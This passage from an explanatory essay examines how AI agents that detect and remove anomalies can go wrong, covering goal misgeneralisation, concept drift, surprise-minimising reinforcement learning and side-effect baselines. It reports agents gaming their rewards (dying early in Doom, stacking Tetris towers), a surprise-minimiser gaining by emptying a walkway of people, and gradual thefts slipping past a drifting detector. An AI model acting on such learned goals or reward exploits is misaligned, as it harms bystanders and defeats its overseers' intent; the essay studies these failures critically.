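In the several years since these experiments, researchers have worked on both preventing and predicting the problem. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels, so a few levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour hardly affect the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score, so that even one such level matters. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training nearly maximises the average reward, but not when it nearly minimises the largest shortfall. In simple grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust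 than ordinary training, although they did not always find the best policy.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what agents do when neither object in front of them is the one they trained on. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

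The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. If the two target objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and learned to value the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have.

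Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Agents evidently generalise in regular ways, but it is hard to predict which feature they will follow.

### What this could mean for an agent that removes hazards

None of these experiments involved removing anomalies, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the university trains its agent in a simulator and rewards it for removing hazards, without ever mentioning anomalies. The agent has already learned from ordinary footage what is usual on the walkway. In the simulator, everything that appeared in that footage is harmless, and everything else, such as an oil spill or a fallen power line, is a hazard. The agent could learn to remove hazards or to remove whatever was not in the footage.

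| | In the footage | Not in the footage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Pedestrian: both goals leave it alone | Electric scooter: only the wrong goal removes it |
| Hazardous | Loose paving slab: only the right goal removes it | Oil spill: both goals remove it |

The simulator contains only pedestrians and oil spills, the two cases where both goals lead to the same behaviour. Both goals earn full reward in every level, so more training of the same kind cannot make the agent more likely to learn the right one. If it learns the wrong one, it will have a removal objective that nobody gave it.

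Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one. That could well be true here, because the agent already has a score for how unfamiliar oil spills and power lines each are, even though they look nothing alike.

The coin experiment suggests putting harmless unfamiliar things in some levels and penalising the agent for removing them. The university would need to keep adding new ones, because a scooter that appears in a hundred levels is no longer unfamiliar. Training that minimises the worst shortfall might need fewer, but it would still need some.

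Brown and Young's results suggest that the order of training could matter too. An agent first trained in a clean factory, where every foreign object is a hazard, might keep a preference for removing foreign objects after it is retrained for a campus. If unfamiliar things were still mostly hazards in the second stage, retraining could strengthen that preference. This assumes that unfamiliarity affects training the way colour or shape does, which these experiments have not shown.

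One reason to worry less about current agents is that many are built on language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about scooters and can identify them as harmless. A small network trained in a maze learns only from its rewards. But an agent that can identify a scooter as harmless may still not leave it alone, because further training can reward the agent for something else.

The agent can therefore remove a harmless person or object because of three different mistakes, and each needs its own correction:

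| Mistake | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of normal | The agent rates slow walkers as improbable at the hospital, where they are common | Footage from the hospital |
| Wrong link from unusual to harmful | The agent correctly rates a chicken costume as rare and concludes that the man inside is dangerous | Evidence about which rare things do harm |
| Wrong learned goal | The agent correctly judges that a scooter is rare and harmless, and removes it anyway | Training in which removing harmless rare things costs reward |

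Better information corrects the first two mistakes but not the last, because there the agent already has the facts right. None of these rows covers an agent that removes the scooter because its instructions say to remove whatever deviates. That agent is doing what the university asked, so the university has to change the instruction.

### When normal itself changes

The agent's model can also become outdated while the agent stays in one place. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) attributes this problem, called concept drift, to changes in the system that generates the data. The model can keep learning in response, but this can go wrong, as even a very simple model shows.

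Suppose the agent counts the bicycles that leave the campus racks each night. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is 4. After each night, the agent moves its average 5% of the way towards the new count:

new average = old average + 0.05 × (count − old average).

It flags any night that differs from the average by more than 3 standard deviations (12 bicycles). To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out random variation from night to night and keeps the standard deviation fixed.

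The library then begins staying open until midnight, and 40 bicycles leave every night. The gap is initially 5 standard deviations. Each update shrinks it by 5%, so after n updates it is 5 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 3.15 after nine updates and 2.99 after ten. The agent flags the first ten nights and then accepts the new pattern.

Suppose instead that the library keeps its old hours and a gang starts stealing bicycles, taking one more every other night. The count rises by an average of 0.125 standard deviations a night, and the agent's average follows behind. If the count rises by c each night, the gap g changes according to

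next gap = 0.95 × g + c,

which levels off at c/0.05, or 20c. The gap therefore never reaches 3 as long as c is below 0.15. For this gang it levels off at about 2.5. After 40 nights, the thieves are taking 20 bicycles a night, as many as the library added, and the agent has not flagged a single one of those nights.

Changing the 5% doesn't solve the problem:

| Share of the gap closed by each update | Updates before a lasting shift of 5 is accepted | Steady nightly rise that always escapes |
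|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | Below 0.03 |
| 5% | 10 | Below 0.15 |
| 20% | 3 | Below 0.6 |

An AI that updates its learned normal quickly soon stops bothering the library's readers, but it also makes it easier for thieves to go unnoticed. One that updates slowly makes theft harder to hide but bothers readers for longer. The rule responds to the size and speed of a change, neither of which shows whether anyone was entitled to make it.

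Removal makes things worse for the readers. Suppose the agent locks the racks whenever it flags a night and leaves that night's count out of its average. The average then stays at 20, a count of 40 stays 5 standard deviations above it, and the agent locks the racks every night for as long as the library stays open late. Leaving flagged nights out is useful because otherwise a gang could steal 20 bicycles a night for ten nights and the agent would come to treat the thefts as normal. But it also prevents the average from adjusting to the readers.

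Real counts vary at random, which weakens both results slightly. About one library night in 44 would be quiet enough to pass, and the average would rise slowly, but acceptance would take well over a hundred nights instead of ten. With a shift of 8 standard deviations, only about one night in 3.5 million would pass. The gang would also set off the alarm on some nights, but if it added only one bicycle every five nights, the agent would flag about one night in 44, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

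Thieves can also adjust their pace when the agent catches them, while the library's readers have no reason to. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) makes this distinction for online shops. Fraudsters who are blocked usually change their attack until it works, so patterns of fraud shift almost constantly. Genuine customers change their behavior for other reasons, such as the season or a redesigned website. A detector that learns only from what it lets through may therefore come to fit the fraudsters better than the customers.

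### The spring of 2020

In early 2020, the coronavirus pandemic changed the behaviour of whole populations within weeks. Visa's advice to banks that year, *How fraud is shifting and how to respond*, notes that many fraud tools look for spending that doesn't fit a customer's pattern. During the crisis, it says, "almost all spending is out-of-pattern", so the share of false alarms inevitably jumps. Visa gives no figure for the increase.

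Visa also warned that criminals were using the surge in online shopping to hide their testing of stolen or guessed card numbers. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reported a sharp rise in fraud alongside the false alarms. A bank that switched off its detector until things settled down would have lost that protection while fraud was rising. Visa advised banks to update their models quickly, decide which alerts to investigate first and tell customers to expect more checks.

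Models that forecast demand had similar problems. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses machine learning to predict whether a shop has an item in stock. According to Fortune (2020), the accuracy of a measure the company used to check this fell from 93% to 61%. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes a survey of banks operating in the UK in August 2020, in which about 35% reported a negative effect on their models' performance. The survey doesn't show how large the effect was.

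*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes how lockdown disrupted forecasts of electricity demand. Demand fell, and its weekday pattern began to resemble a Saturday's. The researchers worked for the French electricity company EDF, whose usual kind of model was typically wrong by about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

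Obst and colleagues brought the forecasts back close to their earlier accuracy with models that learn continuously. They describe the same trade-off as in the bicycle example, between reacting quickly to a change and behaving well when nothing has changed. They eased it with information from outside the French data. They gave one model the lockdown's start date so that it would adapt much faster from then on. They also used figures from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, to anticipate what would happen in France.

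*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) found that French electricity demand quickly rebounded almost to its old level when the government lifted the lockdown restrictions. A model that had fully adapted to lockdown demand would then have treated ordinary demand as a deviation.

Hospitals had to decide whether to keep acting on such a model. Many in the United States use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff when a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to an infection. It predicts one specific harm rather than detecting anything unusual, but the number of patients it flagged grew in the same way. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each hospital system's first coronavirus case with the third week after it. The share of patients who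 set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Some of those alerts were probably right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April after nurses complained that there were too many. If the model had started treatment by itself, the share of patients treated would have more than doubled before anyone knew whether the model still worked.

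### The ozone readings that looked wrong

Discarding whatever looks abnormal can also hide a change that people urgently need to know about. The usual example is the hole in the ozone layer. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley had fallen dramatically. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978 but had published nothing about the drop. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a text for students, NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low ones only when they went back to look.

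In *What did NASA know?* (2017), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt checked this story and found it "mostly true, but not quite". The software did flag any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead. Nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the software interpreted each measurement using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. These covered ozone totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software couldn't reliably process anything far outside that range.

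But Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours of processing the October 1983 readings in mid-1984, and analysed it within days. They first suspected the satellite, which had outlived its intended lifetime of one year. They compared its readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high.

The ground station's data were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. New data from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference. "We tried to take our time and make sure the hole was real," Pawan Bhartia recalls in an interview in *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012). Farman's paper appeared before the conference.

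Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview that a reader quotes below Gavin Schmidt's article, he says the software was flagging about 70% of the October data while no one was looking. Bhartia and McPeters have reputations to protect, so their account needs some caution too. But the conference summary dates from five months before Farman's paper, and Farman himself thought NASA knew by about January 1985. So the claim that NASA found the readings only after his paper appeared is very probably false.

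The corrected story is a better warning about removing abnormal data than the popular one. For several months, scientists had two conflicting readings, and the abnormal one was true. An agent told to delete whatever deviated from normal would have kept the false one. The software had only flagged the abnormal readings. "At least they didn't delete it," Farman said. The scientists could therefore work out which reading was right.

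A temperature record from Alaska comes closer to automatic removal. In December 2017, US government scientists preparing a monthly climate report noticed that data from the town of Utqiaġvik had disappeared. Everything from 2017 and the last few months of 2016 was missing, according to *Alaskan North Slope climate change just outran one of our tools*, an account by one of the scientists. An algorithm that checks weather stations for faults had flagged the readings as probably wrong. Popular Science's *Alaska is warming so quickly that weather algorithms can’t keep up* reports that the warming was real. The scientists were suspicious partly because they remembered how warm the station had been all year, a clue that someone who knew only the published report would not have had.

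Thomas Kuhn gave anomalies a central place in the history of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, works within an accepted theory and expects results to fit it. Discovery begins when someone notices a result that violates those expectations. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, found X-rays in 1895 because a screen across the room from a shielded tube glowed when, as far as anyone knew, it should have stayed dark. If enough serious anomalies resist explanation, scientists may lose confidence in the theory and look for another.

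Kuhn did not think that every anomaly deserves this much attention. A scientist who stopped to examine each one would seldom get significant work done, and most turn out to be explainable within the existing theory. But nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones will. Newton's physics gave the wrong speed for sound and, as astronomers later found, slightly the wrong orbit for Mercury. Physicists kept the theory for decades despite both discrepancies. Research on heat eventually explained the speed of sound without overturning Newton's theory, but Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced that theory with general relativity. If astronomers had deleted the observations of Mercury as errors, general relativity would have lost one of its first successful tests.

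## Agents that act to make the world more familiar

The walkway agent described so far has a model that scores what passes the camera and a separate instruction to remove whatever scores badly. An engineer can combine the two by rewarding the agent for observing things its model rates as probable. The agent then needs no instruction to remove anything. It learns by trial and error which actions keep its observations familiar, and these may include removing people or objects.

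The usual measure of unfamiliarity is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigns to an observation. With natural logarithms, an observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) turned this measure into a working method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. They took the idea from biology. Living things survive by keeping their surroundings orderly. People, for example, build houses with water and heating, which makes life more predictable.

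### A reward for the familiar

At each step t, the agent observes a state s and receives the reward

r = log p(s),

where p is a model fitted to the states it has already seen in the same episode. The reward is therefore surprise with the sign reversed. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state.
2. The current model scores the new state, and the log-probability becomes the reward.
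3. The program adds the new state to its record and refits the model.
4. The agent chooses its next action from the new state, the parameters of the refitted model and the number of steps so far.

An ordinary learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards those that led to a higher total. The record resets at the start of each episode.

This version of Tetris has a board four squares wide and ten high. For each square, the model stores the share of earlier states in which a block filled it. If a block filled a square 5% of the time, leaving the square empty earns log 0.95, or −0.05, and filling it earns log 0.05, or −3.0. The reward for the board is the sum over all 40 squares.

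The policy needs the model's parameters as input because the same board can earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, depending on what came before. Having the parameters also lets the agent learn actions that raise later rewards by changing the model. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot standing outside in changeable weather. Building a shelter brings some unfamiliar sights at first, but after enough time indoors the model fits the inside of the shelter, and the reward stays high.

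### What the agents learned to do

With no other reward, the Tetris agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues rewarded for surviving. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly on the same tasks. They built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

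These are impressive results for a reward that has no term for winning or falling. They depend on the fact that, in all these tasks, things can go wrong in many ways and will do so unless the agent does something useful. A humanoid can fall into far more positions than it can stand in, so the steadiest behaviour is also the successful one.

The agents also found ways to stay in familiar states without playing well. In Doom, they died as soon as possible because each new game began in much the same state as the last, so Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers changed the program to clear the board after a loss and continue the same episode. The near-perfect play came after these changes.

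Another task tested whether an agent would accept more surprise now in exchange for less later. Enemies chased the agent through part of a map, and a safe room lay beyond doors whose positions changed each time. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and greatly lowered it afterwards.

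The experiment closest to a restoration objective used Tetris again. Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's record in advance with a board they wanted, either a box or a checkerboard pattern, instead of starting with an empty record. The agent then arranged the falling pieces to resemble that board. They call this a rudimentary form of imitation. In a similar test, they filled the record with eight recordings of a humanoid walking, and an agent that was also rewarded for walking learned faster and fell less often.

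The agent's target can change even if the record is filled in advance, because the program keeps adding what the agent sees. If the record starts with 100 copies of the checkerboard and the agent then spends 100 steps looking at other boards, those boards make up half of the record. If the agent fails to restore the original state for long enough, its target gradually becomes a different state.

### Which way of lowering surprise pays best

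An agent on the walkway could make its observations more familiar in at least four ways:

| Method | Example | Effect on cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Change the world | Shut the gate to them | They lose the path |
| Avoid variety | Move to a quieter path | None |
| Choose what to observe | Turn the camera to a wall | None |
| Shift the model | Keep watching until cyclists are familiar | They keep the path |

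Changing the model seems the most tolerant approach. In the bicycle rack example, this eventually stopped the alarms about the library's readers. But an agent rewarded for low surprise still gains by removing things that its model describes perfectly.

Suppose a cyclist appears in 10% of minutes, the model has this share exactly right, and nothing else varies. A minute with a cyclist has a surprise of −log 0.1, or 2.30, and a minute without one has −log 0.9, or 0.11, so the average is 0.325 a minute. If the agent keeps all cyclists out, the average falls to zero.

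In general, if Q is the distribution of what the agent observes and P is its model,

average surprise = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q).

Better learning can reduce the KL term, which measures how poorly the model fits, to zero. The entropy H falls only if the world, or the agent's view of it, becomes less varied.

The formula does not favour pedestrians. If cyclists appeared in 90% of minutes, the average would again be 0.325, and a path with a cyclist always in view would earn as much as a path with none.

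Pedestrians vary too. Suppose their numbers and movements add 2 units of surprise a minute, and any new arrangement costs 30 units altogether before the model has adapted to it. Over a ten-hour day, the totals are:

| What the agent does | Total surprise |
|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 1,395 |
| Keeps out cyclists | 1,230 |
| Keeps out everyone | 30 |
| Turns the camera to a wall | 30 |

The figures are invented, but the large gap between the second and third rows doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Most of the surprise comes from people doing ordinary things. The university's camera is fixed, so the agent can't turn it to a wall, and the best remaining option is an empty path.

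### The dark room

Philosophers know a version of this result as the *dark-room problem*. It is an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. According to the objection, an animal that only kept its surprise low should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

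Friston replies that the objection confuses H(s), the variety of an animal's sensations, with H(s | m), their average surprise under the animal's model m. Evolution and experience have shaped this model. A dark room offers little variety, but it is very surprising to an animal whose model predicts food, light and company. Some species live in dark caves, and their models suit those conditions.

Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger would not drive an animal out of a dark room, because the animal can predict growing hungrier. If it predicts that it will eat and then doesn't, it can remove the mismatch by finding food or by changing the prediction, and changing the prediction may be easier. One can answer that animals have fixed predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". But a theorist could explain any behaviour by adding a prediction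 that the animal will do it, and Sun and Firestone worry that such explanations are empty.

Defenders have offered other answers. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimising surprise over the long term requires the animal to explore, and so to leave the room. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, hold that some predictions about the body's needs are innate and carry great weight, which could explain why an animal finds food instead of revising those predictions.

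Whether an engineered agent would stay in the dark room depends on where its model comes from and whether the model can change. Friston's reply works for an animal because the animal already had its model when it entered the room. SMiRL's model normally starts each episode empty and adapts to whatever the agent sees, so it has no prior expectations that would make the dark room surprising.

The university could instead fix the model permanently to its original footage. An empty path would then be surprising, so closing the path would increase the agent's surprise. This is an improvement, but the agent would treat every later change as a deviation, and it could still lower its surprise by reducing ordinary variety. If the fixed model is a bell curve of walking speeds centred on 1.4 metres per second, average surprise is lowest when everyone walks at exactly that speed. It is then half a unit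 lower per walker than when speeds vary as they did in the footage.

Berseth and colleagues mention related methods that minimise the KL divergence between observed states and a fixed target distribution. On its own, KL also rises when observations are too uniform, so such an agent would avoid the dark room. But it would still try to preserve the proportions in the original footage, such as the ratio of cyclists to pedestrians. If wheelchair users became more common on the campus, the agent would gain by bringing their share back down.

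Thornton adds a further complication. He imagines four robots that film a football match and minimise surprise, when a pink blob appears in a corner of the picture:

- One bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It moves about to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier.
- One uses the statistics of the image, in which blobs are common, and does nothing.
- One uses the texture of neighbouring pixels. It wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
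- One knows about football and the everyday world. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Clark answers that natural selection would eliminate robots with unsuitable measures. That may be true of animals, but a university buying an agent would have to rely on the designer's choice. Even when a detector cannot act, its results depend on the features it uses. Berseth and colleagues note that the choice of observations strongly influences what a surprise-minimising agent does. They see this as an opportunity, since designers could set a task by choosing what the agent observes. They also suggest using surprise to discourage unusual behaviour by the agent itself, which might catch cases where it exploits a mistake in its reward. The learned normal would then restrain the agent rather than the people around it.

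### When a quieter world is a better one

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested when minimising surprise produces useful behaviour. In a maze where nothing else moved, an agent trained to minimise surprise learned to stand still, much like an agent that stays in a dark room to avoid surprise. It also scored zero in the Atari game Freeway. An agent trained to maximise surprise found the goal in the maze and scored reasonably well in Freeway.

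The results were reversed in a game where butterflies move at random and the player scores a point for each one it catches. The surprise-maximising agent avoided them. The surprise-minimising agent hunted them down, because each butterfly it removed left fewer possible arrangements of the screen. It did this although it did not receive the points and nobody had written an objective to remove butterflies. Its behaviour counts as a success only because the game's designers chose to reward catching butterflies. The agent would have behaved the same way if they had asked the player to protect the butterflies.

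Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between raising and lowering surprise. After each episode, it compares the variety of what it saw with the variety a random agent saw, and it learns to favour whichever direction makes the bigger difference. This worked in the maze, in Tetris and on a large map with butterflies. On a small map, catching the butterflies and avoiding them changed the variety by about the same amount, and the agent settled on avoiding them.

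In some other games, including Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained to score points experienced about as much variety as one acting at random, so controlling surprise in those games has little to do with playing well. The method therefore helps when the designer wants to prevent disorder, and somebody has to know beforehand that the task calls for this. The choosing agent can't work this out from its own measurements, because they only track how much it can change the variety around it.

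### Workers with steady habits

In Tetris, the variation comes from falling blocks. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied the method to a setting where it comes from people. They simulated an office in which a program sets hourly electricity prices each day, and workers shift their use to cheaper hours. The program's main aim is to reduce what the building pays for power. Arnold and colleagues added SMiRL's reward with a weight α:

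total reward = energy reward + α × surprise reward.

The program observes how much electricity the workers use each hour, so low surprise means that they use it in the same way from day to day, as Arnold and colleagues state. The researchers think this is good for the workers too, who would adjust to a stable system instead of making sense of an unstable one.

The best weight on familiarity was about 0.12. With it, the program reached the same energy reward as an ordinary one in about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, and the workers' consumption became steadier. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 and above, the program settled on worse prices than the ordinary one did.

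As a side effect, the workers moved their consumption out of the expensive hours and bunched it just before them. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the electricity grid if many buildings did the same. They attribute the problem to a cost that the simulation left out, not to surprise minimisation, and propose changing the reward to spread consumption more evenly. Their explanation is fair, but the example also shows that a population can become more troublesome even as it becomes more predictable.

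The simulated workers respond to prices and have no lives outside work. A real worker might start coming in early so they can leave in time to collect a child from school, or stop using the kitchen during a religious fast. Either change would count as extra surprise for the program. Although it could not forbid the change, it could learn to set prices that make the old routine cheaper.

The formula also sets no level at which habits are steady enough. For each hour, the reward is

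−log σ − (s − μ)²/2σ²,

where s is that hour's consumption, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on earlier days. If the model fits, the last term averages one half, so the average reward is −log σ − ½. Halving σ adds 0.69 to the reward, whether the workers' consumption was erratic or already almost constant. In the office, the energy reward limits how far the program pursues this. An agent whose only goal was familiarity would have no such limit.

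### There is always a next 5%

A detector connected to a gate can also keep narrowing what it accepts, even if it isn't trained to minimise surprise. Whether this happens depends on how the engineer sets the threshold.

Suppose the agent removes everyone whose density is at or below a fixed level τ, and then refits its model to those who remain. If the removed share is a, the density of everyone left becomes

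new p(x) = p(x) / (1 − a).

This is higher than before, because the same total probability now covers fewer people. Everyone left was already above τ, so nobody falls below it after the refit, and later passes remove nobody.

Suppose instead that the agent removes the least typical 5% and refits. Some 5% of the remaining people are now the least typical, so it removes them as well. After n rounds, the share of the original population still on the path is 0.95ⁿ. For the bell curve of walking speeds, the range narrows like this:

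| Rounds | Original walkers left | Speeds still accepted (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.91 to 1.89 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.99 to 1.81 |
| 5 | 77% | 1.10 to 1.70 |
| 14 | 49% | 1.24 to 1.56 |
| 45 | 10% | 1.37 to 1.43 |

After 14 rounds, more than half the walkers are gone, though the agent never removed more than one in twenty at a time. Walking at 1.6 metres per second was ordinary at the start, but now nobody left walks faster than that.

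New arrivals don't stop the process if the agent learns only from people it lets through. Suppose a new crowd with the original mix of speeds comes every day. Each day, the agent models the walkers it accepted the day before, and the cut-off trims 5% from their range. By the fourteenth day, the agent turns away more than half of the crowd.

An engineer might prefer to remove anyone more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule falls between the other two. Each removal shrinks the standard deviation, which puts a few more people outside the limit. If the population follows a bell curve, the removals level off after about 15% of people have gone, about three times the share removed in the first pass.

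A fixed density level therefore seems safer, although it has the problems described earlier with scales and small groups. The advantage of a fixed share is that it keeps the number of alarms at what the guards can handle. That makes sense while guards only investigate, since looking at the strangest 5% each day does not shrink the next day's crowd.

### Saints and blue dots

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim described a similar process among people in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). He imagined a society of saints without ordinary crime and argued that small faults there would cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere. For theft to disappear, people would have to respect property much more, and they would then also punish minor dishonesty that they had previously only disapproved of.

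Durkheim concluded that crime is a normal part of any society, and that some of it is useful. His example was Socrates, a criminal under Athenian law whose independence of thought helped prepare a new morality. In Durkheim's account, as under the 5% rule, removing the worst cases exposes milder ones to the same treatment. For Durkheim this happens because people's feelings grow stronger, while under the rule it follows from arithmetic alone.

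*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's judgments widen in this way. In the basic experiment, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. This share then fell in stages to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other.

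As blue dots became rare, the first group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change affected dots near the middle of the range. The second group's judgments hardly changed. Levari and colleagues ran seven studies:

| Judgment | Participants | Change in the share of target cases | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dot blue? | 21 | 50% to 6% | Basic experiment |
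| Is the dot blue? | 39 | 50% to 6% | Participants knew the share would fall |
| Is the dot blue? | 91 | 50% to 6% | Some had instructions to be consistent, and some of these could win $10 |
| Is the dot blue? | 37 | 50% to 6% | Sudden fall for some participants |
| Is the dot blue? | 22 | 6% to 50% | Rise instead of fall |
| Is the face a threat? | 48 | 50% to 6% | 800 computer-generated faces |
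| Should the study go ahead? | 84 | 33% to 4% | 240 research proposals |

(The participants include comparison groups for whom the share stayed constant.)

Participants judged what counted as the target more broadly in all six studies where it became rarer, and more narrowly in the one where it became more common. In the statistical model, the chance of a bonus made the shift about 30% smaller, while the instruction to be consistent did not reduce it by itself. In the last study, participants became more likely to reject ethically doubtful proposals, such as giving people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

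The samples were small and consisted of Harvard students, and there is no objective answer to whether a blue-purple dot is blue. But *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two replications of the result for colours. One explanation is that people judge a case partly by its rank among those they have seen recently. A judge who used rank alone would follow something very like the 5% rule.

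The effect does not always occur. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people searching pictures for a target usually do the opposite and miss more targets when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review evidence that the widening appears mainly when participants get no feedback on whether their answers were right, and that feedback can reverse it.

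They also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. When they tested it on data where that category was rare, the network correctly classified all the common cases but only 61% of the rare ones. The network had a single hidden unit, so the result is weak evidence about today's large models, but it does show that machines need not widen their categories as people do. A classifier trained to make few errors tends to favour the common answer, whereas a detector that always flags a fixed share of cases has to keep finding new ones.

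A guard who reviews the agent's alerts at the university could therefore become stricter even if the agent's threshold stays fixed. As thefts became rare, the guard might start to suspect people who were only looking at the bicycles. Feedback could help prevent this, but removal makes feedback harder to get. The university can learn whether a flagged man steals anything if the guard watches him and lets him pass, but if the agent shuts the gate on him, no theft occurs whether or not he planned one, so the university can't tell whether the removal was a mistake.

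## Restoring an earlier state and undoing other people's changes

To stop its agent from narrowing what it accepts, the university could give it a fixed target and tell it to restore the walkway to the way it was on Monday morning. By Friday, several things have changed:

- Gardeners have planted a tree.
- The wind has knocked over a litter bin.
- A thief has taken a bicycle.
- A student society has put up a table, which it had permission to use until Thursday.
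- The agent has had a guard move a bench to let an ambulance through.

A caretaker with the same instruction would probably pick up the bin, put back the bench, report the theft and leave the tree alone. The agent can't work this out by comparing Friday with Monday, because the comparison shows only that all five things changed. The result also depends on using Monday as the baseline. If the thief had come on Sunday night, the bicycle's absence would be part of the state to restore, and its return would be a deviation.

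An agent's *baseline* is the state it compares the present one with. Most of the relevant research on baselines is about the related problem of how to stop an agent from doing needless damage while it works on something else.

### Three baselines

An engineer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room but can't list everything the robot should leave alone on the way. If nobody mentions a vase, the robot may knock it over. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, handle this with a general penalty for changing things. The agent receives

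r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far s has departed from s′, and β sets how much that matters. With a well-chosen β, the robot walks round the vase, because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

If r is zero, only the penalty remains, so the agent has a restoration objective: it does best by keeping the world as close as it can to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show in their experiments what such an objective would reward, although they did not set out to study one.

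They compare three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

On Friday, the university's agent would judge the five changes like this:

| Change since Monday | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
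|---|---|---|---|
| New tree | Deviation | No deviation | No deviation |
| Fallen bin | Deviation | No deviation | No deviation |
| Stolen bicycle | Deviation | No deviation | No deviation |
| Society's table | Deviation | No deviation | No deviation |
| Moved bench | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation only when the agent has it moved |

With either of the inaction baselines, the agent ignores whatever it did not cause, so it leaves the tree alone but also leaves the bin on the ground. An agent whose only goal is to stay close to an inaction baseline can get a perfect score by never acting. If the baseline is the starting state instead, the agent has a reason to pick up the bin, but it has the same kind of reason to dig up the tree.

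### How far is the present from the baseline?

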